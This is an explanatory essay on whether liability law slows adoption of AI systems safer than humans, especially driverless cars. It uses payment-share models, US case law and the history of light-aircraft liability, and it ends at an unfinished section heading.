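# Does Liability Slow the Adoption of AI Systems That Are Safer Than Humans?

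## What does liability law charge for, and what counts as safer than a human?

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully caused to someone else. Injured people enforce it through private lawsuits. It is meant to compensate them and to give people and firms a reason to prevent accidents they would otherwise have to pay for.

A machine that takes over a human task, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan, may cause fewer accidents than the people it replaces and still cause some. Its maker can be made to pay for those, whereas people who cause accidents often pay for only a small part of the harm. If the gap is wide enough, lawsuits could raise the price of the safer option or keep it off the market. Much of the argument depends on who pays after an accident, which is easiest to see by following one injury through American law twice.

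### The injury with a human driver

A driver looking at a phone hits and kills a pedestrian at a city crossing. Her family can sue for negligence, but to win they must prove that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have and that this carelessness caused her death. If the driver had been sober, attentive and driving slowly, and she had stepped out from behind a parked van, the family would probably recover nothing.

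Here the claim is strong, but collecting on it is harder. Bryant Walker Smith's *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) reports that most states required only $25,000 of liability insurance per death, about one motorist in eight had no insurance, and the median household had a net worth of $69,000. US regulators put the full cost of a road death to society at about $9 million. The payment share is the fraction of the harm that the responsible party ends up paying, and for a driver with minimum cover and no other reachable assets it is about 0.3%. The $9 million is more than a jury would normally award, because it includes a value for life itself, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. But $25,000 is still little more than 1% of $2 million, the median award in Smith's data when a family wins a case over a driver's negligence.

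Most claims never reach a jury. Insurers handle the great majority of crashes without a lawsuit, and of the roughly 4,000 vehicle injury cases that ended in federal district courts in 2015, only 3% reached trial. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little reason to sue a driver with no money, so many families with a sound claim never file it.

Some human drivers, such as those delivering parcels, work for an employer who is generally liable for their negligence on the job and can pay for it. A robotaxi that replaces a taxi firm's drivers may therefore compete with a business that already bears much of the cost of its crashes, but one that replaces private cars does not.

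### The same injury with no driver

If software had been driving, the family would have no careless driver to sue, and the claim would move toward the carmaker, the software developer or the fleet operator, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. No federal statute settles who is liable, so state law governs. Lack of money is less of an obstacle to compensation, since California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of insurance for driverless testing, about 200 times the usual minimum for a private driver.

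The family's case now falls under product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. John Villasenor's 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives an example of a manufacturing defect in which a company accidentally ships one car with a flawed prototype of its braking software. The company owes damages for the resulting crash even if it took every possible precaution, because manufacturing defects fall under strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careless.

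If a driving system behaves as its engineers intended and still hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family can claim a design defect. They must generally show that the design was unreasonable, often by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury without costing too much or making the product less useful. Although this is called strict liability, in practice it comes close to negligence. The family's lawyer might argue, for example, that the car should have slowed beside the parked van. Smith expects plaintiffs to argue that a human driver, or another automated system, real or hypothetical, would have avoided the crash.

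Either argument can be hard to answer, because changing a few lines of code seems to cost almost nothing. In February 2016, one of Google's research cars pulled out in front of a bus. Its software and its human test driver had both predicted that the bus would yield. Google then changed the software to treat buses as less likely to yield. A plaintiff can present such a change as the obvious alternative design, but a car that yields more readily also makes slower trips, and a jury has to weigh the added safety against the delay.

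Juries may also expect more of a machine. In one of Smith's hypotheticals, a careless driver runs a stop sign and hits a second car that had the right of way. A person driving the second car responsibly would owe nothing. But if software was driving it, the injured passengers may argue that the software should have detected that the other car wasn't slowing and swerved, and they might recover some or all of their damages from the software's maker.

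Smith's collection of about ten years of American verdicts and public settlements gives a rough idea of how much worse the maker fares in motor vehicle death cases that get that far.

| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,670 | 230 |
| Verdicts for the defendant | 38% | 64% |
| Median public settlement | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Median award when the plaintiff won | $2 million | $5 million |

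Awards against manufacturers are two and a half times as large as those in negligence cases, but manufacturers win far more often. Multiplying the plaintiffs' success rate by the median award gives about $1.2 million for negligence and $1.8 million for product liability. This is only a rough comparison, because medians are a poor substitute for averages and the two kinds of case differ. It does suggest that the difference in liability between drivers and manufacturers comes less from harsh juries than from manufacturers' ability to pay.

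For minor injuries, the comparison may even reverse. Proving a design defect takes expert witnesses, so a pedestrian with a broken wrist could find a product suit too expensive to bring, whereas a human driver's insurer would have settled. Some companies may choose to pay small claims quickly, but nothing obliges all of them to.

Punitive damages punish especially blameworthy conduct and come on top of compensation. Together with legal costs, they can push the payment share above 1. Their frequency is uncertain. Smith cites one analysis that found them in 4% to 27% of product liability cases, compared with 1% of negligent driving cases, and another that found them in only 1% of the product cases that plaintiffs won.

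### Laws that limit the claim

Legislatures can limit the family's claim in several ways. A damages cap limits how much an injured person can recover. If a jury awarded $1 million for lost income and $4 million for grief, and the state capped damages for grief at $250,000, the family would receive $1.25 million. A safe harbour protects defendants who meet stated conditions. For example, a carmaker that had passed a specified safety test might owe nothing even if the family could prove that a better design was possible.

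Preemption is the rule by which federal law displaces state law, including state lawsuits. Congress used it in 2005 to protect car rental companies. About a dozen states had made these companies pay for their customers' negligence, which the industry said cost it more than $100 million a year. The Graves Amendment ended that liability wherever the company itself had not been negligent. The drivers probably could not have paid most of that money, so the law left some victims with less. Federal law can also preempt state rules without blocking lawsuits. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would override state bans on building driverless cars, but Greenberg Traurig notes that it would not shield their makers from ordinary injury suits.

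Two kinds of time limit apply to liability claims. A statute of limitations starts to run when a claim arises, usually at the injury, and pushes victims to sue promptly. According to Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), a summary of a Supreme Court ruling, a statute of repose runs from the defendant's last culpable act or omission, because legislators have decided that liability should end at some point. For a manufacturer, that usually means the sale. If a state sets a ten-year limit and a car sold in 2026 kills the pedestrian in 2037, her family's claim expired before the accident. Courts can pause a statute of limitations for a victim whom extraordinary circumstances kept from suing, but they cannot pause a statute of repose, according to FindLaw's record of the same ruling.

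### Safer than which humans?

A count of accidents means little unless it is divided by the amount of activity, such as miles driven by a car or cases reviewed by a diagnostic program. The human benchmark is the accident rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, and small choices in how it is calculated can greatly change the result of the comparison.

American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to national totals in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports a human rate of 4.06 for the four cities where the robotaxi company Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. The national rate counts a collision between two cars once, while the city rate counts each driver involved and leaves out freeways. Waymo's rate was 1.28, which is 68% lower than the city rate. Comparing it with the national rate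 would be careless, and would make it look only 39% lower.

The city comparison comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them. Federal rules made operators of automated cars report even trivial scrapes, whereas more than half of all American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. To adjust for this, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they could not match the human miles by time of day. Without some such adjustment, though, Waymo's cars would look far worse than they are.

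Whether a machine is safer than a human also depends on which humans it is compared with. Alcohol-impaired driving played a part in 31% of American road deaths in 2014, although roadside tests found illegal alcohol levels in only 1.5% of drivers on weekend nights and 0.4% on weekdays. If impaired drivers cover one or two miles in every hundred, the death rate without them is about 30% below the average. A machine that cut deaths by 20% would therefore be safer than the average driver but not the average sober driver. For public safety, the average driver is the better comparison, provided the machine replaces drunk drivers too. A negligence suit sets a higher standard, since the reasonable person is sober and watching the road. The human's car also matters, though perhaps less than the driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*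 (2026) cites an insurance comparison in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Even if driverless cars have fewer accidents in total, some of those accidents may be of a new kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. An earlier matched study that Jang cites found that automated vehicles were over five times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk, but it included cars with only driver assistance, so it is weak evidence about driverless cars.

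The clearest example of a new kind of accident involved a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran her over and then dragged her, probably making her injuries worse, whereas most human drivers would have stopped and looked.

Finally, a lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes. If automation halved the rate but made travel so cheap and easy that people covered twice as many miles, the number of crashes would stay the same.

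### One accident in court, thousands in the data

Suppose human drivers in some city would kill 100 people and driverless cars would kill 40, ten of them in crashes no human driver would have caused. With driverless cars, 60 fewer people would die. The families of the 40 can sue, but the people who would otherwise have died do not know who they are, and nobody owes the carmaker anything for saving them.

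In each lawsuit, the jury considers one crash and whether a reasonable change in design would have prevented it. Smith writes that the tens of thousands of injuries the system prevented elsewhere will generally be irrelevant. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, would rather the public judged the technology on data "collected over millions of miles". That makes sense for a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars, but it does not settle what a company owes a woman its car has dragged along a street, just as a surgeon's good record does not excuse a careless operation. Fewer crashes do help the maker by producing fewer plaintiffs. Smith expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", but it is unclear whether that slice will cost more than the small one carmakers pay for today.

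Smith divides the cost of liability into exposure, which is the size of the cost, and uncertainty, which is how unsure the maker is of that size. A company that can predict its exposure adds it to the price of its product, as it does the cost of steel. Smith estimates that in an imaginary country where every car drives itself, the charge would be about 8 cents a mile if automation halved the cost of crashes and the industry paid 54% of the rest. Smith admits that the 54% is essentially arbitrary. Collecting the same yearly sum from buyers of new cars would add $15,000 to the price of each one.

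Uncertainty about liability can slow adoption even when the average cost stays the same. Two firms might each expect to pay $10 million a year on average, but one will pay almost exactly that, while the other has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion and will otherwise pay nothing. The second firm may struggle to find an insurer, charge extra to build a reserve, or delay deployment. A taxi service can raise its fares as claims come in, but a manufacturer cannot raise the price of a car it sold years ago. New liability rules can add to this uncertainty. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, says that other states rejected such rules partly for that reason.

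Neither kind of cost is automatically a fault in the law. If driverless cars kill pedestrians, their price should include the cost of those deaths, and somewhat slower adoption is the right result. The question is whether liability delays adoption more than the machine's real harms justify. Showing that it does requires evidence that the machine is safer than the people it would actually replace, under the same conditions, and that fear of lawsuits caused the delay. Companies hold products back for many other reasons, including that the products do not work yet.

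## When would liability block a machine that causes fewer accidents?

Someone choosing between a human and a machine weighs the cost of accidents against everything else, such as wages, sensors and the time a trip takes. Let k_H stand for the human's other costs per mile and k_A for the automated machine's. Let p_H and p_A be their accident rates, and L the harm an average accident does, in dollars. The buyer does not face all of that harm, only the payment share, which is s_H for the human and s_A for the machine. The machine's share falls on its maker first, but a maker has to recover its costs from customers, so it ends up in the price. A buyer who cares only about cost will choose the machine if

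k_A + s_A·p_A·L ≤ k_H + s_H·p_H·L

If the other costs are equal, they and L cancel out, and liability blocks the machine when s_A/s_H is greater than p_H/p_A. So if the machine is n times as safe as the human, liability blocks it only if its maker pays more than n times the share of the harm that the human pays.

Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles, each causing $100,000 of harm, and pay for half of it. They cause 20 cents of harm a mile and pay 10 cents. A machine five times safer causes 4 cents of harm a mile, so its maker would have to pay more than 2.5 times that harm before the machine's liability cost exceeded the human driver's. A machine that is only 20% safer causes 16 cents of harm a mile. If its maker pays for all of that harm, the machine's liability cost is 6 cents a mile higher than the human driver's, even though it causes less harm.

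| Machine's accident rate compared with the human's | Harm per mile | Payment share above which liability blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 16 cents | 0.625 |
| 50% lower | 10 cents | 1 |
| 68% lower | 6.4 cents | about 1.6 |
| 80% lower | 4 cents | 2.5 |

The 68% row uses the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of city drivers, on the assumption that the same gap holds for injury crashes. At that level of safety, a maker that paid for all the harm its cars caused would still pay less than the drivers it replaced.

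### Underpaid human harm

In practice the other costs differ, and then liability can leave the machine with too small an advantage even where it does not block it. If buyers had to count all the harm, they would accept an extra cost per mile of up to (p_H − p_A)·L for the machine. They will actually accept only (s_H·p_H − s_A·p_A)·L. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − s_H)·p_H·L + (s_A − 1)·p_A·L

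The first term is the harm that humans cause and don't pay for. The second is whatever the machine's maker pays beyond the harm the machine causes. If the maker of the machine that is five times safer pays for exactly the harm it causes, buyers should accept up to 16 cents of extra cost a mile but will accept only 6. The 10-cent gap comes entirely from harm that humans don't pay for. If juries and lawyers pushed the maker's payments to 1.5 times the machine's harm, the gap would grow by only 2 cents. The overcharge would become the larger problem only if the maker paid more than 3.5 times the harm.

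People who complain about lawsuits against manufacturers usually object to the second term and propose cutting s_A. For the machine that is 20% safer, a legislature could equalize costs by cutting the maker's share from 1 to 0.625, which leaves more than a third of injured people's losses uncompensated. Or it could raise the human's share from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance by requiring drivers to carry more insurance. Cutting the maker's share gives it less reason to prevent crashes, since preventing one would save it $62,500 instead of $100,000, whereas requiring more insurance gives human drivers more reason to be careful. The cut is probably easier to pass, because the insurance requirement puts a visible charge on nearly every voter who drives.

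How far s_H falls below 1 depends on the harm. A driver with minimum insurance and no other assets pays about 0.3% of the cost of a death, so a maker paying in full would need a machine some 360 times safer to owe the same amount on average. For a dented door or a broken wrist, the driver's insurer may pay nearly the full cost. The 0.5 in the example is illustrative, and the true average could be much higher or lower.

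The machine's share is just as uncertain. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. A maker that left every victim fully compensated after lawyers' fees would therefore have a payment share above 2, which would block the machine that is twice as safe but not the one that is five times safer. Most victims recover less than their full loss, and many never sue, which lowers the share. In Smith's data on death cases that went to a verdict, the expected award against a manufacturer was about one and a half times that against a negligent driver, which suggests a smaller gap. A machine with a third fewer fatal crashes would offset that difference, but only when compared with drivers who could pay.

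Lawyers who have studied the same doctrines disagree about whether liability will hold back driverless cars. Smith thinks product liability is probably compatible with their adoption, because total crash costs will shrink so much. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, examine how juries would treat particular kinds of crash and conclude that manufacturers are right to worry. The two views can coexist partly because juries may treat some crashes more harshly than others. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* raises the possibility that courts are biased against new kinds of risk, even when the product is safer overall. Suppose a quarter of the crashes of the machine that is five times safer are of a kind no human driver would cause, and its maker pays exactly the harm in the rest. The maker would have to pay seven times the harm in those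 unusual crashes before its average share reached 2.5 times the harm. That is a high multiple, but a few punitive verdicts might reach it.

### One defect in every car

The adoption condition uses average losses, which don't show how much losses vary from year to year. If 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million claim, and they make mistakes independently, their insurer pays about $10 million a year on average and between about $4 million and $16 million in nearly every year. If 1,000 cars run the same software, a single flaw can cause that claim for every car, so the same average can come from a 1% yearly chance of owing $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the law adds to this risk, because a design defect concerns the whole product line and exposes the maker to claims over every unit.

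The example somewhat overstates the danger. The flaw would show up in the first few crashes, and an attentive maker could stop the fleet or send out a fix before the other 990 cars crashed. The exposure is greatest for flaws that are hard to notice or slow to do harm, and for firms that keep their cars on the road after warning signs.

For the machine that is five times safer, with its maker paying claims in full, the extra charge for bearing this risk would block adoption only if it exceeded 6 cents a mile, which is one and a half times the expected claims. For a machine that is only twice as safe, any extra charge would block adoption.

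Liability insurance may be unavailable at first. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, point out that insurers lack data on a new technology's accidents and their costs, and that high premiums can keep small firms out. Large firms can insure themselves, though their wealth may attract more lawsuits. Even modest expected liability could therefore leave a market to a few rich companies. That need not slow adoption, but there would be less competition to lower prices.

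### Harm to strangers and extra miles

Buyers take full account of their own injuries, whoever pays for them, but they can ignore harm to other people unless the law makes them pay for it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, models this problem in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which considers a future in which every car drives itself. In the model, each crash involves two cars and costs each owner $25,000, so the cost to society is $50,000.

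Suppose one owner, A, could avoid 0.025 crashes a year by spending $1,000 more on a safer car. Society would save $1,250 in crash costs, but A would save only $625 and so won't buy the car. A will also drive too much for the same reason. Another 1,000 miles causes 0.015 more crashes, which cost society $750 but A only $375, so A will drive those miles even if they are worth only $500 to A.

In Shavell's model, strict liability doesn't fix this. If A and B pay each other $25,000, each still ends up $25,000 worse off, as if neither had paid. Moving the liability to the manufacturers doesn't help either, because A's manufacturer pays B and recovers the money from A through a charge per mile, while A collects from B's manufacturer. Shavell concludes that strict manufacturer liability, which many scholars recommend for driverless cars, would lead to about the same safety and mileage as no liability.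 Buyers would want safe cars in either case, because without liability they would bear their own injuries.

Shavell proposes that each side pay damages to the state. A and B would then each bear the full social cost of the crash, $25,000 in personal loss plus a $25,000 payment. Victims would receive none of the damages, but Shavell argues that they can insure themselves more cheaply than the courts can compensate them. Both owners would gain by hiding the crash, although driverless cars would record it and the state could demand the records.

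The equivalence result assumes that everyone is both a possible victim and a possible injurer. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb does not owe the carmaker $25,000 in return, so her claim adds a real cost to driving near her. Shavell accepts that strict liability gives fairly good incentives where victims and injurers are different people, provided that careless victims lose their claims. The model therefore does not support the claim that suits by pedestrians have no effect.

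Shavell's model also has no human drivers, so it cannot show whether liability delays replacing them. It does imply that if, during the transition, human drivers remain under a negligence rule while driverless cars are subject to strict liability for all the harm they cause, the humans will take proper care but drive too much, since a careful driver owes nothing for a crash that happens anyway. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?* recounts that Shavell showed in a 1980 paper that negligence and strict liability both encourage care, but only strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. Under negligence, s_H would therefore be below 1 even if every motorist were fully insured and every victim sued.

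A low s_A also makes each extra automated mile too cheap. A liability shield that speeds the replacement of human drivers can therefore also encourage trips that nobody would take at the full price.

### Different rules for humans and machines

The difference in payment shares can come from the legal rules themselves. In *Automatorts* (2019), a preliminary draft, Columbia law professor Eric Talley studies the period when human and automated drivers share the road. He starts from the standard economic model of an accident, in which a driver and a potential victim, such as a pedestrian, can each make an effort to reduce the chance of a crash. In this model, drivers take no care if they never have to pay, and pedestrians take none if drivers always have to pay, even to reckless pedestrians. Several fault-based rules lead both to take the right amount of care.

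Talley then replaces some of the drivers with software. Its designer decides in advance, at a cost, what fraction of situations the software will handle. It never crashes in those situations but does nothing useful in the rest, where only the pedestrian can take care to avoid an accident. Real driving software degrades more gradually, but this simplification shows when the machine is worth having at all. If an encounter between a careful human driver and a pedestrian costs society $1 on average, counting both effort and accidents, and one in which only the pedestrian takes care costs $4, the software must handle more than three-quarters of situations to be worth encouraging, however the courts treat it.

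In this model, it makes no sense to ask whether the software was careful at the moment of the crash, so the law has to judge the design, much as product liability already does. A rule of negligence in design can work, though Talley finds that ordinary damages may be too small, since a designer who pays only for injuries ignores the effort pedestrians make to avoid the car. A rule that makes designers pay regardless of fault and allows no defence based on the victim's conduct fails, because pedestrians stop taking care and designers spend too much making up for it. Talley lists Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina among the states that have refused to apply their usual rules on careless victims to product claims. If Helland and Tabarrok are right that owners of old aircraft took more care once they could no longer sue the makers, people do respond to such incentives.

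Liability becomes an obstacle to adoption when the designer faces strict liability, even with a defence against careless victims, while the human driver is liable only for negligence. If an accident happens even though everyone behaved properly, the human driver owes nothing, while the machine's maker owes full damages. In the adoption condition, s_H is zero for these accidents and s_A is at least 1, so no improvement in safety short of perfection closes the gap. Talley concludes that this would discourage adoption, though the draft takes the number of automated cars as given and does not model the choice to buy one. Most American courts do not judge designs by so strict a rule.

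In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose deliberately writing the imbalance into law. Operators and victims would pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers would pay for all the rest. The rule is meant to give manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research, and they expect it to make safer robots cheaper and drive unsafe ones out of the market. That reasoning works when a safe robot competes with a dangerous one, but when it competes with a person who owes nothing for blameless accidents, the rule raises only the robot's price.

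Guerra and Pi (2024), in *Tort Law for Robots*, argue that the best rule depends on how far the technology has developed, because the law must balance buyers' reasons to adopt safer machines against makers' reasons to research them. In the adoption condition, a maker that pays for all the harm saves 4 cents a mile by preventing one crash in every 2.5 million miles, while a maker that pays for a quarter of it saves 1 cent. The quarter share makes today's machine cheaper to buy but gives the maker less reason to build a better one. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, study research by a single firm that is subject to both product liability and general tort law and sells robots that can run autonomously or under human control and may injure outsiders.

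Galasso and Luo put the research decision into one equation. A firm has an old product with expected profit b_O and a probability r_O of injuring someone, and could develop a new one with b_N and r_N. Each injury costs the firm H in expected liability, including staff time and damage to its reputation, which insurance doesn't cover. Trying harder raises the chance of success, x, at a cost of x²/2. The firm does best by setting

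x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H

If the new product is as profitable as the old one and cuts the injury risk from 20% to 10%, the firm will aim for a 10% chance of success when H is 1 and a 20% chance when H is 2. More liability makes the firm work harder on the safer product. Liability discourages only riskier products, and it has little effect on a product that would be far more profitable.

Here the firm pays the same amount, H, for each injury from the old or new product. If it paid only half as much for injuries from the old one, the gain would disappear, because 20% of H/2 equals 10% of H. So in this model, liability holds safer machines back only when the firm pays less per injury for the old technology than for the new.

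Some evidence supports this pattern. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore of large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Firms with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size when those costs were low or moderate, and less only when they were very high. These are correlations, and the positive one may arise because firms that innovate a lot face more claims.

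### Liability for not using the machine

People can also be sued for staying with the old method. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time, so the owner could fairly say it had followed the normal practice of the trade.

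In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not having a radio receiver, even though tug owners did not generally have them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap and would have prevented a large loss, so a careful owner would have had one.

Applied to driving, this rule would raise s_H. Suppose courts made a delivery company pay the full cost of every crash that an available machine would have avoided, and half the cost of the rest. A machine that is five times safer would have avoided 80% of the company's crashes, so the company's share would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and its bill from 10 cents a mile to 18, more than four times the machine's liability bill. If the machine is only 20% safer, the company's share would rise to 0.6 and its bill to 12 cents, still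 below the machine's 16. The rule therefore helps least with machines that are only slightly safer, which are the ones liability is most likely to block.

It would also reach some users long before others. Hand's reasoning relied on the radio being cheap, and a court is unlikely to call a family careless for keeping a ten-year-old car. The threat of liability also has little effect on a driver with no assets to lose. Companies with fleets and assets are more likely targets.

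Courts do not always follow Hand's ruling that custom alone cannot settle whether a company took reasonable care, and even that ruling lets juries treat common practice as evidence. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that judges rely on custom to decide cases about negligence, defective products and medical malpractice, and that this taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. A company that does what its competitors do has a ready defence. A company that tries something new loses that defence, even if the new thing is safer, while a competitor that waits is not penalised for the delay. If every firm reasons this way, the custom never changes, because the pressure to adopt comes only after most of the trade has adopted.

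### Do the lawsuits make products safer?

Cutting s_A looks like a good way to speed adoption if lawsuits add little to safety, but not if p_A rises as a result. Two pairs of law professors debated this in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2010. Polinsky and Shavell ask how much product liability for widely sold goods adds to the pressure that manufacturers already face from regulators and from customers who avoid dangerous products. They find no measurable gain in safety for the three such products that researchers had studied: light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine. They also note that insurance already compensates many victims and that legal costs are high. They conclude that product liability is often not worth having for widely sold goods, even when juries apply the law correctly.

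Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the evidence is too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Researchers had done only a few studies, with rough data, and two earlier reviews of the same work had reached no firm conclusion. John Graham's study of car safety, which Polinsky and Shavell rely on, found that liability contributed to most of the improvements it examined and seemed to speed up some of them. Customers are also slow to learn that a product is dangerous. Firestone's defective tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. If lawsuits and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut lawsuits. Their underlying claim, which no cost-benefit study could refute, is that someone wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker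 to account.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that failing to detect an effect in poor data is weak evidence that there is none. But one of their objections helps the other side in the case of driverless cars. They call aircraft a misleading example because whatever keeps a plane in the air also keeps its passengers safe, so manufacturers would work on safety without any lawsuits. Much the same is true of a driverless car's software and the people inside the car, since a robotaxi that kept crashing would soon have no riders.

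Pedestrians have no such protection, since a car can serve its passenger well while passing too close to everyone else. Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability concerns a firm's own customers. They consider the argument for liability to strangers stronger, because strangers can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. Their reasoning gives some support to a law that bars riders from suing, but much less to one that bars pedestrians.

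## Did lawsuits nearly end light-aircraft production in the United States?

People who think lawsuits can destroy an industry often cite light aircraft. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *Shipments of Complete U.S. Aircraft, 1971-2007*, a table built from government and industry records. General aviation covers all civil flying except the airlines', from two-seat trainers to business jets. The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

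The value of shipments fell much less than the number of aircraft shipped, because business jets kept selling. Manufacturers shipped $1.8 billion worth of aircraft in 1978 and $2.4 billion worth in 1994, a drop of about two-fifths after inflation. Production of the small piston-engined aircraft that private pilots buy nearly stopped.

Cessna, the largest maker of light aircraft, stopped building them in 1986, and its rival Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. In 1994 Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason" the company had closed its single-engine production lines, according to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*. Meyer was lobbying for a law to limit that exposure, and Congress passed one later that year, ending most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old.

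### Claims on aircraft decades old

Until 1994 federal law set no time limit on these suits. Light aircraft often fly for 30 years or more, so in the mid-1980s the manufacturers faced possible claims over about 200,000 aircraft, nearly all sold in earlier years. The industry called this its long tail of liability. Cessna defended one suit over a 47-year-old aircraft.

After manufacturers stop production, they can still be sued over aircraft they have already built. In 1993 Cessna was still spending about $20 million a year on liability and fighting some 200 lawsuits over aircraft it had built before 1986, according to *Indirect Effects of Product Liability on a Corporation* (Sontag, 1994). Sontag had a stake in the issue, since his company made ignition parts for aircraft engines and had faced more than 35 major claims itself.

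Beech, the third big manufacturer, studied 203 crashes over four years and reported that none resulted from a defect in design or manufacture. It still spent an average of $530,000 per accident on legal costs and payments. The industry chose to incur some of this expense. The political scientists Tarry and Truitt (1995) report in *Rhetoric and Reality* that the manufacturers fought nearly every case, whatever its merits, and feared that admitting even a small defect would reduce sales.

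Cessna was liable for its old aircraft whether or not it built new ones, so closing its production lines saved only the future claims over aircraft it would otherwise have built. In 1986 the industry spent $210 million on liability for about 200,000 aircraft in service, or $1,050 each. If a new aircraft brought claims at that rate for 30 years, its maker would have to set aside about $16,000 at the time of sale, assuming 5% interest. General Aviation News' *The bottom line* (2005) reports that Cessna's chairman gave a figure of $40,000 to $50,000 on an aircraft that sold for $85,000. Most of that was probably for claims over aircraft sold long before.

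A charge of $16,000 on an $85,000 aircraft would put off some buyers, but it is a true cost of selling one more. The rest of the liability bill is harder to pass on, because buyers could avoid it by choosing a used aircraft or, as Sontag points out, one from a foreign maker with few old aircraft in America. A manufacturer that added the whole bill to the price of its new aircraft would lose customers and then have to divide the bill among those who remained.

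The liability tail threatened the firms' survival. Sontag says that by 1987 Piper, with sales of only $75 million that year, was paying $30 million for an insurance policy that did not cover the first $25 million of claims. Rodriguez says Piper had no outside insurance that year, so the details are uncertain. In 1991 the French firm Aerospatiale dropped a plan to buy Piper because it could not get enough protection against claims. Ed Bolen, a Senate aide who worked on the 1994 law, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that buyers did not know how to value a company with such a tail.

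### The bill per aircraft sold

In 1987 Cessna, Beech and Piper said that product liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for each aircraft they built. Tarry and Truitt explain how a manufacturer could reach such a number. Suppose it has 100,000 aircraft in service and pays $20 million for insurance in a year when it builds 200 aircraft. Dividing the premium by 200 gives $100,000 per new aircraft, although the insurance costs only $200 for each aircraft it covers.

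The table below does the same arithmetic for the whole industry. It divides the liability bills of 1976 and 1986 by the number of aircraft shipped in three different years, including years other than the bill's own.

| Aircraft shipped | With the 1976 bill ($24 million) | With the 1986 bill ($210 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,451 (1976) | $1,550 | $13,600 |
| 17,811 (1978) | $1,350 | $11,800 |
| 1,495 (1986) | $16,100 | $140,500 |

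The liability cost per aircraft rose about ninetyfold between 1978 and 1986, from $1,550 to $140,500, because the industry's total bill grew nearly ninefold (a little more than fourfold after inflation) while sales fell to a tenth. If sales had stayed at their 1978 level, the cost in 1986 would have been $11,800 per aircraft, and more than nine-tenths of the increase would have disappeared. The increase would also have mostly disappeared if sales had collapsed but the bill had stayed at $24 million.

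John Baker, who headed the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), blamed the manufacturers. In a 1988 letter that Tarry and Truitt quote, he called liability judgments a symptom of bad business decisions and "some lousy products". He argued that if the industry were selling 20,000 to 25,000 good aircraft a year, insurance per aircraft would cost little more than it had in the mid-1970s. But at those volumes, the industry's 1986 liability costs would come to $8,400 to $10,500 per aircraft, about three times the 1976 figure after inflation. AOPA later campaigned for the 1994 law.

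The $24 million and $210 million figures come from a study that the General Aviation Manufacturers Association commissioned in 1986, the year Congress received the industry's first bill to limit its liability. No outside audit of the figures has been found, but they are widely repeated. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, conclude that a 775% rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and 775% is exactly the rise from $24 million to $210 million. Shipments also fell by 90% between those two years, so their result, taken at face value, attributes the whole decline to liability costs.

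### What else happened after 1978

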